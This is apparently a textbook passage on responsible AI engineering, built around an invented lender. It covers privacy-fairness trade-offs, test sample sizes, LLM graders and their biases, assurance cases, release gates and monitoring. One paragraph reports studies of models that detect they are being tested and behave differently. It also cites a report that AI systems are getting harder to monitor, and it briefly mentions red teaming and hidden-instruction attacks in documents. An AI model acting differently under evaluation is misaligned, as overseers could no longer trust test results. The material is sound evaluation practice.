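Differential privacy can help protect a model against false records planted in its training data. Strobel and Shokri point out that privacy and resistance to false records have much the same requirement, that a few records should not change the model much. But they see a conflict between privacy and another kind of security. Training an image classifier to ignore small malicious changes to its input made it easier to tell which pictures had been in the training data, at least with the methods tested so far.

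Fairness and privacy can also improve together. In several of the tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, giving underrepresented groups more weight in training slightly reduced the privacy risk, probably because the models fitted those groups better. A team should look for such measures first, since they don't weaken either requirement.

### A procedure, worked with five models

When no design satisfies everyone, the lender uses five steps:

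1. Test whether the conflict is real or comes from one design.
2. Drop every option that breaks a hard limit.
3. Drop every option for which another is at least as good on every measure and better on one.
4. Choose among the rest.
5. Record the reason and who bears the cost.

Suppose the lender has tested five scoring models on the same past loans. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups in the share of good borrowers whom the model would have refused. The last column is the share of refusals in which the main stated reason passes the auditor's test. All the figures are invented:

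| Model | Accuracy | Fairness gap | Truthful reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88.0% | 6 points | 80% |
| Q | 87.6% | 2 points | 80% |
| R | 87.2% | 3 points | 100% |
| S (R with differential privacy) | 85.5% | 5 points | 100% |
| T | 86.9% | 4 points | 95% |

The model's hard limits are a gap of at most 4 points and truthful reasons for at least 95% of refusals. These limits are looser than those for the finished product, where loan officers handle borderline cases and replace doubtful reasons.

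The lender starts with S, because private training raised the gap from 3 points to 5. It tries 50 other settings and a second private training method, and adds more past loans from group B, but the gap never falls below 5 points. The lender therefore treats the conflict as real with its present data.

The hard limits then rule out three models. P breaks both limits, Q gives a false main reason for one in five refusals, and S has too large a gap. Of the remaining two, R is more accurate than T, has a smaller gap and gives more truthful reasons, so the lender chooses R.

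The fourth step was easy here because only one model was left. If Q had given truthful reasons in 95% of refusals, the lender would have had to choose between Q and R. Q makes 40 more correct decisions a month than R and has a smaller gap, but a loan officer would have had to correct the reason in up to 5% of its refusals.

The table has no column for privacy, so S looks no better than R on any measure. A team that dropped S for this reason would overlook the privacy protection it was built to provide. The lender ruled out this privacy method because it broke the fairness limit, but the privacy requirement still applies. To meet it, the lender removes inputs that barely improve the score, never shows scores to outsiders, and restricts access to the training data. R must then withstand the membership attack for every borrower. If it fails, none of the five models is acceptable, and the lender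 has to build another or let loan officers decide.

### Weighted scores, hard limits and deliberation

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways to resolve such conflicts. The simplest is to put one requirement ahead of all others, which takes little effort but rules out any balance between them. Another is a weighted score. The team puts every measure on the same scale, multiplies each by a weight for its importance, and adds up the results. This forces the team to state its priorities, but the weights are partly subjective.

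In the next table, the worst of the five models on each measure gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weights are for accuracy, fairness gap and truthful reasons, in that order:

| Weights | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.61 | **0.81** | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.70 | **0.79** | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | **0.80** | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

Three sets of weights produce three winners, so a team that prefers a certain model can find weights to justify it. The scale can also change the result. Q wins with the weights in the middle row, but if the lender removes S, a model nobody wanted, the range of accuracy narrows and P beats Q by 0.70 to 0.65.

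A more serious objection is that weights let small gains for many people offset harm to a few. P makes 80 more correct decisions a month than R. But if both models treat group A alike, P also wrongly refuses 36 more people in group B each month. With enough weight on accuracy, P still scores higher than R, even though the people who gain are not the ones who lose. A hard limit prevents this because it rules out a model with a gap of 6 points, however accurate the model is.

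Defenders of weights can reply that someone also has to choose the hard limit, and that this choice affects which models are acceptable. With a limit of 2 points, the lender would have no acceptable model. With a limit of 5, S would be acceptable, and the lender would have to compare its privacy with R's accuracy. A hard limit also treats nearly identical results differently. With a limit of 4, a gap of 4.0 points passes and one of 4.1 fails, although a test could hardly tell them apart.

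This reply is correct, but limits still have two advantages over weights. People affected can understand and dispute "a gap of at most 4 points" more easily than "a weight of 20%". The lender can also set the limit before it sees any results, which makes it harder to favour a particular model. Weights are more useful for comparing options that already meet the limits, provided the team checks whether a modest change in the weights would change the winner.

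Discussing the limits with affected people can help the lender set them. The lender could invite 20 people, including refused applicants, borrowers from both groups and someone who has been in debt, to two paid meetings. It would show them percentages and individual cases, such as a person wrongly refused a loan for car repairs and another who received a loan they could not repay. The participants could then say which errors they consider worse and what would make up for them.

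Deliberation takes weeks, and 20 people cannot represent everyone. The lender also chooses the participants and the cases, and can ignore their recommendation. It should therefore publish the recommendation and explain any departure from it. Deliberation is a good way to decide whether the limit should be 4 points or 2, but a poor way to choose between R and T, because one model is better on every measure.

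### Who decides, and what they record

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish three levels of decision. Governments and regulators set principles and rules, organisations set policies for trade-offs, and practitioners follow those policies rather than their personal preferences. Without such policies, engineers make trade-offs case by case, often unaware of how their choices affect others.

At the lender, a lawyer identifies the options that the law rules out. The board sets the hard limits after hearing from affected people and the data protection officer. The product manager chooses among the options that meet those limits. Data scientists build the options and report every measure, including the unfavourable ones, but they do not set the limits, because they would be judging their own work. Whoever authorises the release checks that the team followed this division of responsibilities.

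The board has an interest in profit, so this arrangement does not guarantee a fair limit. The data protection officer can record an objection, and the board must answer it in writing.

For the decision itself, Sanderson and colleagues adapt six conditions from medical ethics. A team may override one aim for another only if it has a stronger justification for doing so, a realistic chance of achieving its purpose and no morally better alternative. It must also infringe the overridden aim as little as possible, minimise the harmful effects and treat the affected people impartially. Two teams could still apply these conditions differently, so the record needs their reasoning as well as their answers. The lender's record for the scoring model might read:

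| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Differential privacy raises the fairness gap from 3 points to 5, above the limit of 4 |
| Alternatives tried | 50 other settings, a second private method, more past loans from group B |
| Decision | Use R without differential privacy |
| Reason | S breaks the fairness limit, and the lender can protect the training data in other ways |
| Who bears the cost | Past borrowers in the training data, who lose a mathematical guarantee; applicants and the lender, who face about 80 more wrong decisions a month than with P |
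| What reduces the cost | Fewer inputs, no scores shown to outsiders, a membership attack on every new version, and a loan officer's review for anyone who contests a refusal |
| Who decided | The board set the limits, and the product manager chose the model |
| Objections | The data protection officer wanted another three months of work on S |
| When to reopen | The attack identifies any borrower more than 60% of the time, a private model reaches a gap of 4 points, or a year has passed |

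## Testing the requirements before release

The lender chose model R from its results on past loans, but applicants will deal with a product that also contains a form, a payslip reader, an assistant and loan officers. The team now has to find out whether that product meets each requirement. Different requirements need different kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Requirement it suits | What it misses |
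|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, with the same cases for every version | The payslip reader returns the amount and pay period on the page | Cases that nobody put in the set |
| Test by group | Wrongful refusals are rare in both A and B | Groups that nobody recorded |
| Simulated conversations, in which a language model plays the customer | The assistant rarely gives a wrong date or rate | Things that only real customers do |
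| Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the product break a requirement | Nobody can reach another customer's record | How often ordinary use goes wrong |
| User study | Applicants can find a wrong figure in a refusal letter | How people act when their own money is at stake |
| Check of the whole product | Every income that reaches the model covers one month | Which component caused a failure |

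The whole-product check reveals the fault with fortnightly pay. A tester fills in the real form as someone paid fortnightly would, uploads a two-week payslip and reads the resulting letter.

Simulated conversations can cover combinations that a person writing test cases would skip. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests of an ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. For each conversation, a program randomly chose a scenario, a language, whether the customer had logged in, and a length of five to nine customer messages. The lender could vary loan types and payment problems in the same way, and use ordinary code to check every date in the replies against the contract.

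### How many cases a test needs

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if all n cases pass, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,750 with one failure.

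The team has to choose the number of test cases beforehand. If it runs 3,000 and adds 1,750 more whenever it sees one failure, hoping to pass under the second rule, a product exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The lender's limit for wrong dates and rates is 1 in 2,500 conversations, so a test that allows no failures needs about 7,500 conversations. The engineers aimed for half the limit, or 1 in 5,000. Even if they met that target, 7,500 conversations would contain 1.5 failures on average, and the assistant would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows some failures is fairer. With 48,600 conversations and up to 12 failures allowed, an assistant at the limit still passes only 5% of the time, but one that meets the engineers' target passes 82%.

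These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the team writes 30 questions and has a program reword each one 100 times, it has 3,000 cases, but they aren't independent, because an assistant that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the others. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 30 independent cases, which is enough to support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

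Comparing groups takes many people. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of questions correctly for one group and 85% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop (the test's power) at a 5% significance level, the team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 300 people in each group, the test would miss the drop more than half the time.

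Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people. The lender allows a gap of half a percentage point in the rate of wrongful refusals. To tell a rate of 1.0% from one of 1.5%, the team needs about 7,700 people in each group whom the loan officers would approve, but group B has only 6,000 applicants in total each quarter. The team can add applications from earlier quarters. It should also report the range of gaps that fit the data.

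### Twenty gates at once

A release gate is a check that a version must pass before it goes to users. Suppose the lender has 20 independent gates, each of which wrongly fails a good version 5% of the time. The chance that a good version fails at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Staff who see most good releases fail will soon stop taking the gates seriously.

The lender could repeat a failed test once with fresh cases and stop the release only after a second failure. The chance of stopping a good version would then drop to about 5% across all 20 gates. But a fault that a single test catches 80% of the time would stop the release only 64% of the time. The lender therefore allows repeats for faults that do little harm if missed, such as slow answers, and uses larger samples where it has set a hard limit. It records which rule applies to each gate before anyone sees a result.

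### Red teaming and user studies

Red teaming finds ways to break the product but doesn't measure its failure rate, because the testers choose what to try. The lender hires a security tester, a debt adviser and someone who writes in a dialect that many customers use. It gives them goals from its threat model and hazard list, such as "get another customer's balance" or "get the assistant to agree to a missed payment".

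If testers find no flaws, the product may be sound, or the testers may have lacked time or skill. Having two teams test separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, which suggests it found about half of all flaws, so there may be 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four. The number remaining is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones.

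The engineers repair each flaw and add a test for it to the fixed test set. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures into tests, and it reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is the company's own account, but the practice takes little effort.

User studies need similar care with numbers. The lender requires at least 90 of 100 test readers to find a wrong figure in a refusal letter. A letter that works for only 85% of readers would still pass this test about one time in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the letter works for at least 90%, the lender would need 96 successes out of 100. It also has to recruit people who resemble its applicants, including some who read slowly or in a second language, rather than use its own employees, who already know what a payslip should say.

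### Language models as graders

Ordinary code can check a date, but not whether a reply was misleading or demeaning. People would need 1,620 hours to read 48,600 conversations at two minutes each. Many teams therefore have a language model grade the answers, but the grader's errors distort the result.

Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. It flags sθ of the answers correctly and f(1 − θ) wrongly, so it reports a rate of

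r = sθ + f(1 − θ).

With a true rate of 2%, a grader that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers reports 1.6% + 4.9% = 6.5%. Three quarters of the answers it flags are fine. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (r − f)/(s − f) = (6.5% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 2%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for language models. When s and f are close, the correction divides by a small number and becomes unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

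The lender has to measure s and f by having people label some of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step, and the interval is wide when failures are rare. If the grader judges 10,000 answers and people have labelled 200 failures and 200 good answers, the corrected rate is 2%, plus or minus about four percentage points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from f. If the grader actually flags 6.5% of good answers, the true failure rate could be zero.

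Labelling 5,000 answers drawn at random would narrow the range to about one point either way. But those labels alone would give 2% plus or minus 0.4 points, so for this task, using the corrected grader makes the estimate less precise.

The lender does better by using the grader to sort the answers first. People then read all 650 answers that the grader flags and 1,000 of those it doesn't. They can expect to find about 160 failures among the flagged answers and four among the 1,000 others. These 1,650 readings give an estimate of the failure rate that is accurate to about half a percentage point, and they give the engineers about 160 failures to study.

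The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of comments by scientific reviewers. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper used those rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. At the lender, the grader might catch 80% of failures in standard language but only 50% in a dialect. Correcting the dialect results with the standard-language rates would then turn a true failure rate of 4% into an estimate of 2.4%, so the lender measures s and f separately for each.

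### What graders miss and what sways them

A grader can flag a failure without anyone acting on it. Zhang and colleagues compared human reviews of the ordering assistant's conversations with the automatic checks. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the release gate caught none of them. Many defects only appeared across several messages. In one scenario, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a newly discovered dairy allergy and told the assistant to confirm the order anyway. Judging the assistant's response requires checking the items already in the cart against the allergy.

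The grader had written notes about suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it put 113 of those 114 under "brand voice". The release gate did not use these scores anyway and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules. This is one company's product, and a better-designed gate would have done better. The lender can avoid these problems by giving the grader one question per requirement, then planting known failures and checking that each one stops the release.

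Irrelevant details can also change a grader's verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed graders pairs of answers, one known to be better, and altered something that should not matter. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when a grader saw the same pair twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by five models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two models from 2024.

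Emotional tone and fake citations still affected the newer models' marks, and all five models marked down the better answer when it contained padding. On questions with a definite answer, the alterations lowered the models' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of the rewriting may have made the answers less clear, in which case a lower mark was partly deserved.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. These models cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 language models, but a typical one's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone. Both kinds of grader tended to fail on the same cases, so they are not independent checks.

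The direction of a grader's bias depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the graders it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models grading answers about images tended to score their own answers higher, so the lender should use a different developer's model to grade its payslip reader. The lender can test any grader by taking 200 answers that people have labelled, making each one longer or more apologetic without changing its content, and running the grader again. It needs this test because the available ones compare pairs of answers, whereas its grader judges one at a time.

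### Why good results may not carry over to use

Test cases may not resemble the ones a product meets in use. Kästner describes an invented start-up whose speech recognition beats its rivals on research data, but whose customers send noisier recordings. A lender that tests its payslip reader on clean scans would have the same problem when applicants send photographs taken at home.

One remedy is to test a new model on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. The lender deletes conversations after 30 days, but it still has about 50,000, which it can use if testing is one of its stated purposes for keeping them. The method works less well for a new function, because no past conversations involve it. The test also becomes less realistic after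 the new model's first reply, because the customer's next message responded to the old model.

Contamination means that test cases, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. This is most likely with public benchmarks. The lender can write 300 new questions of the same kind as its old ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A much lower score on the new questions suggests contamination, although the new questions may also be harder.

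Repeated tuning similarly makes results look better than they are. Suppose engineers try 50 versions of the system prompt on the same 1,000 cases, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the best version will show a rate of about 3.4% by luck. The versions usually fail on some of the same cases, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The lender keeps a second set of cases that the engineers cannot see, uses it once for the release decision, and then replaces it.

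Models can also suspect that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could distort results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially, for the better if the stated purpose was correct and for the worse if it was wrong.

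That result is reassuring about those models on those tasks, but a lender cannot assume that its own tests will overstate risk rather than understate it. It can remove obvious clues, such as a customer called "Test User 7", and run the same cases with and without them to see whether the answers change. It could also search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

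### Putting the evidence together

The team collects its results in a table with one row for each requirement. Part of the lender's might look like this, with invented results:

| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 2,500 conversations leave a wrong date or rate | 48,600 simulated conversations with the whole product | 9 failures, which supports a rate below about 1 in 3,100 | Met |
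| The assistant reads only the logged-in customer's record | A program in place of the model requests every forbidden record | The software refused every request | Met |
| At least 90 of 100 readers find a wrong figure in a refusal letter | Study with 100 readers | 93 found it, but the true share could be as low as 87% | Met as written |
| The software refuses at most 1 in 100 group B applicants whom two officers would approve | 4,000 such applications from past quarters | 36 refusals (0.9%), but the true rate could be as high as 1.2% | Not shown |

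"Not shown" is a separate verdict from "failed". Without the "not shown" verdict, someone will probably record the last row as a pass, because 0.9 is less than 1. The third row shows a weakness in the requirement itself, which set a limit for the sample but didn't specify a level of certainty.

A table does not explain why meeting these requirements makes the product acceptable. An assurance case, also called a safety case when it concerns safety, is a structured argument from evidence to a claim. Its authors state the main claim, divide it into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and explain why the smaller claims are enough. The lender's might begin:

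- **Claim:** the assistant does not cause customers to pay late.
- **Argument:** it could do so by giving a wrong date, moving a payment by mistake or leaving a question unanswered.
- **Evidence:** the simulated conversations, the test of the confirmation screen, and the share of questions that end without a usable answer.
- **Assumption:** the contract database is up to date.

A reviewer can now challenge the argument as well as the evidence. For example, the assistant might correctly give a due date of 5 March as "05/03", but a customer used to American dates might read it as 3 May and pay late. All the evidence would be sound, but the argument's list of causes of late payment would be incomplete.

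The main weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the claim to be true. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the danger. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An assurance case can also go out of date as soon as the product changes, and its neat structure can make weak evidence look stronger.

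The lender can reduce these risks by writing the argument before it has the results and paying someone outside the team to look for counterexamples. It can also state, for each claim, what result would make it withdraw that claim. These steps make it easier to notice if the lender changes its argument to fit the results, though they do not remove the bias.

### What model cards leave out

When a team buys a component, much of the evidence has to come from the supplier. One source is the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and it is now common on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

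Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared such cards with what guidelines ask for. From 26 ethics guidelines and several other sources, they drew up a list of 43 requirements for documenting a model. They then examined ten cards, five of which earlier studies had singled out as good examples and five of which belonged to popular models:

| Source | Requirements covered, out of 43 |
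|---|---|
| The European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI | 34 |
| The original model card format | 20 |
| Five recommended cards, taken together | 13 |
| Five cards of popular models, taken together | 11 |

All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results, and almost all stated the intended uses. None covered explainability or user autonomy, and there was almost no information on fairness. Some cards mentioned possible bias but did not explain how anyone had looked for it. No card discussed trade-offs, such as losing accuracy to protect privacy.

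Ten cards from one site are a small sample, and large vendors may publish more elsewhere. The count also shows only whether a card mentions a subject, not how good the information is. Some gaps are understandable, because a developer who releases a model for general use cannot know how a lender's staff will overrule its decisions. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see the cards as marketing, and propose turning them into standard requirements documents.

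The lender can use the 43 requirements as a list of questions for its vendor before signing the contract. If the vendor can't answer a question, the lender runs its own test or records the gap in its assurance case. It also writes a card for its finished product, with separate results for groups A and B, so loan officers don't have to rely only on a description of the model.

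## Deciding on release and keeping the requirements met

One row of the lender's test results is marked "not shown", so someone has to decide whether to release the product anyway. The company should settle who decides and what the options are before the results arrive, because most failures seem minor when a launch date is close.

### Who may approve and who may block

At the lender, the managing director approves each release. The owner of a requirement can block a release that fails it, and only the board can overrule the block, which it must do in writing. Because the owner loses nothing by blocking a release, the owner must also state which test result would lift the block. The product manager prepares the decision but cannot approve it, because a late launch counts against them.

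American bank regulators have moved away from prescribing such arrangements. In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old guidance covered separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers in detail. Under the new guidance, the quality of a review depends on its "rigor and effectiveness" rather than on organisational structure. iason's *FED*, a consultancy's summary, still lists independent reviewers with enough authority to influence changes to a model. The new guidance is not enforceable. It also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover the lender's assistant even if the lender were an American bank.

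The new approach suits small companies, which may not have enough staff for separate departments. But a rigorous review achieves little if the company can ignore it, so even a small company should name someone who can stop a release.

### What to do about a failed requirement

The managing director has four options:

- **Fix the product** and repeat the tests. This is the normal choice when the team knows the cause.
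- **Narrow the product** if the failure affects only some cases. For example, the assistant can show the contract to customers with two loans instead of answering their questions about dates.
- **Grant a time-limited exception** if the possible harm is small and reversible, and an extra safeguard covers it.
- **Stop the release** if the product breaks a hard limit or a law and narrowing it does not help.

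The lender never grants exceptions to hard limits or legal duties. The requirement marked "not shown" is neither. The rate of wrongful refusals in group B was 0.9% in the test but could be up to 1.2%, and the limit is 1%. The team suspects that the payslip reader misses overtime pay on some payslips. The managing director signs this exception, with invented figures:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
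| Who bears the risk | About 11 to 14 applicants a month in group B who receive a wrong refusal |
| Extra safeguard | Two loan officers read every automatic refusal within two working days and reopen the wrong ones |
| Owner | The head of lending, who can switch off automatic refusals |
| Expiry date | 30 April 2027, three months after the software starts handling all applications |
| Trigger for withdrawal | 20 or more wrong refusals in group B in one month |
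| Condition for meeting the requirement | At most 25 wrong refusals in group B over the three months |

The trigger allows for chance variation. Group B has about 1,200 applicants a month whom the officers would approve, so a product exactly at the 1% limit would wrongly refuse 12 of them a month on average. It would wrongly refuse 20 or more in about one month out of 50. If the true rate were 2%, it would do so in about four months out of five.

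Waiting for more data will probably not help, because the product has only an 11% chance of meeting the condition in the last row if the rate stays at 0.9%. If the engineers repair the payslip reader and the rate falls to 0.5%, the chance is about 96%. An exception therefore needs a planned repair as well as a date.

The software enforces the exception's expiry date, because an exception that someone has to remember to end could easily become permanent. From 1 May, unless someone enters a new approval for the exception, the software can approve applications or refer them to a loan officer but cannot refuse them.

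### Staged release

A staged release gives the new version to a few people before everyone gets it. The lender first runs its scoring model in shadow mode, in which the model scores real applications while loan officers make the decisions. The team can compare the scores with the officers' decisions without putting any applicant at risk. Shadow mode works less well for the assistant, because customers' next questions depend on its replies. The lender therefore gives the assistant 5% of conversations for two weeks, then 25%, then all of them.

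Suppose a fault harms customers in 1 conversation out of 100, and the team needs two weeks to notice. In that time, the fault would reach about 250 customers with a full release and about 12 with a 5% release.

Small stages are much less likely to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects 1 in 2,500 conversations has a 61% chance of not occurring in the first stage's 1,250 conversations. If no fault appears in those two weeks, the lender can conclude that the assistant has no frequent fault, but must keep watching for rare ones.

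The lender picks the 5% at random. If it started with employees or volunteers, it would probably hear little from people who write in a dialect or use a screen reader.

### Monitoring the product in use

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on 87 papers and on workshops with government staff and about 200 outside experts. It distinguishes six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps running, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do when monitoring revealed an anomaly. The lender deals with the second problem by writing an action and a responsible person next to each alert.

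The lender can check some requirements immediately, but others depend on what happens to customers later:

| Requirement | When the lender knows | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads only the logged-in customer's record | Immediately | Requests that the software refuses |
| Few customers are left with a wrong date or rate | After weeks, when staff reread the conversations of customers who paid late | Customers who ask the same question twice |
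| Few wrongful refusals | After weeks, when two officers have reread a sample | Appeals and corrected incomes |
| At most 15 in 100 approved borrowers default | After a year or more | Missed first payments |

The delay in the last row is a serious problem. In the earlier example, the lender approved 7,320 loans a month, so it would approve about 88,000 in the year it takes to learn whether January's borrowers kept up their payments. Missed first payments give some warning, but the lender would not spot borrowers who pay for six months and then run out of money.

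The lender also monitors its assumptions, such as how often applicants get paid. If a large employer switches from monthly to fortnightly pay, the share of two-week payslips rises within weeks, long before anyone defaults.

An alert limit has to balance false alarms against missed faults. The engineers aimed for one wrong date or rate a month. An alert set at three errors a month would go off about once a year even if the assistant met that target. If the rate rose to four errors a month, the same alert would go off in 76% of months, but an alert set at six would go off in only 21%. The lender chooses three because a false alarm takes only a few hours to check.

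Complaints and appeals help find new kinds of fault, but they are a poor measure of how common those faults are. If one in 20 wrongly refused applicants complains, five complaints may represent 100 wrongly refused people. One group may also complain less often than others, perhaps because its members expect no answer. The lender labels each complaint with the hazard it suggests and sends it to that hazard's owner. The lender also rereads a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

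### Rollback and incidents

Rollback means returning to the previous version. In a fictional example from Kästner, a model update causes a major outage at a speech-recognition start-up. The team spends a long night trying to restore the old version and then has to repeat many customers' transcriptions by hand. The lender avoids this by keeping the last version ready to run and practising the switch back to it every quarter.

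Suppose an update makes the assistant give wrong payment dates for one type of contract. An alert goes off at 10:00. By 10:15, the head of customer service has switched off answers about dates, without waiting for anyone to find the cause. By 11:00, the engineers have restored the old model with its old prompt and settings, because nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt. They search the conversation log for everyone who received a date from the faulty version and find 140 people. The lender writes to them the same day and refunds any late fees. It also adds the case to its fixed test set, and a lawyer checks whether the lender has to report the incident.

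Rollback does not reverse decisions the faulty version already made. If the fault was in the scoring model, the lender has to reopen the applications it refused. The old version may also contain a security flaw that the new one fixed, in which case switching off the function is safer than rolling back.

### When a supplier replaces the model

The lender can leave its own code unchanged and still end up with a different product, because the vendor decides when to replace or retire its language model. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe mentioned the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors". The lender's contract gives it 30 days' notice, which it uses to repeat every test that depends on what the language model reads or writes:

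| Test | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip reader, by language and type of payslip | Yes | The new model may misread different payslips |
| Simulated conversations about dates and rates | Yes | It may follow the prompt differently |
| Harmless questions and messages from people in distress | Yes | The vendor may have changed when the model refuses |
| Paired questions with different names and dialects | Yes | Differences between groups may have grown |
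| Hidden instructions in documents | Yes | Attacks that used to fail may now work |
| Error rates of the model that grades answers | Yes | The grader may miss the new model's mistakes |
| Whole product, from form to letter | Yes | A wrong income from the reader changes the score |
| Program that requests every forbidden action | No | It tests only the surrounding software |
| Scoring model with correct incomes | No | It does not use the language model |

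The two exceptions apply only if the lender changes nothing else at the same time. If the new model comes with a new function, such as web search, the security team must also repeat the test of forbidden actions.

After the tests, the new model goes through the same stages as any other release. If it fails, the lender keeps the old model for as long as the vendor offers it, limits what the assistant does, or switches to a second vendor whose model it has already tested. To catch unannounced changes by the vendor, the lender asks the assistant the same 500 questions every night. If the assistant usually gets five wrong but gets 15 wrong one night, someone calls the vendor.

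### What studies of companies have found

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. They read every paper without using generative AI. Of the studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. All nine reviewers had published studies that qualified for the review, and five of them work at Microsoft Research. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners in Western companies report, but much weaker evidence of which practices prevent harm.

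Awareness of AI ethics has probably grown. In one study, 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons over time compared different people. Earlier studies mostly describe individuals improvising, while those since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets.

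More than 120 papers found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the necessary expertise. In one, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they selected to justify the model. More than 120 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development, and more than 100 mention that tools and guidelines are too general for daily use. These counts show how often researchers came across a problem, not what share of companies have it.

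Incentives explain part of the lag. People who test for fairness or privacy often have to work within a product team's schedule and budget, and managers resist when the work costs money or delays a launch. This work is even harder in start-ups. Ali, Christin and colleagues found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) that employees who raise ethical issues take on great personal risk. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same research adds that frequent reorganisations break up the working relationships these employees need.

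Practitioners win support by making the work easier, or by pointing to customer demands, the company's reputation or regulation. Deng and colleagues warn that arguments based on profit can turn the work into a branding exercise. The lender can change the incentive by counting a release as on time only if the tests are complete.

The review reports that boards for reviewing algorithms are rare and often lack clear power, resources or a place in the development process. A company can check whether its own board has influence by counting the releases the board stopped or changed in the past year. If there were none, the board probably has no influence, though it may have seen only good products.

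Outside participation has increased since 2023, mostly in testing. Teams usually consult users after settling the main features, and often only through a researcher who passes on their views. Experts are expensive and rarely available when a product team needs them. When a company pays outside evaluators, it also controls what they assess and on what terms. The lender can reduce these problems by consulting refused applicants before it designs the form, and by letting its outside testers publish their findings.

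Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, so their findings may apply better to the scoring model than to the assistant.

### Whether there is a gap between principle and practice

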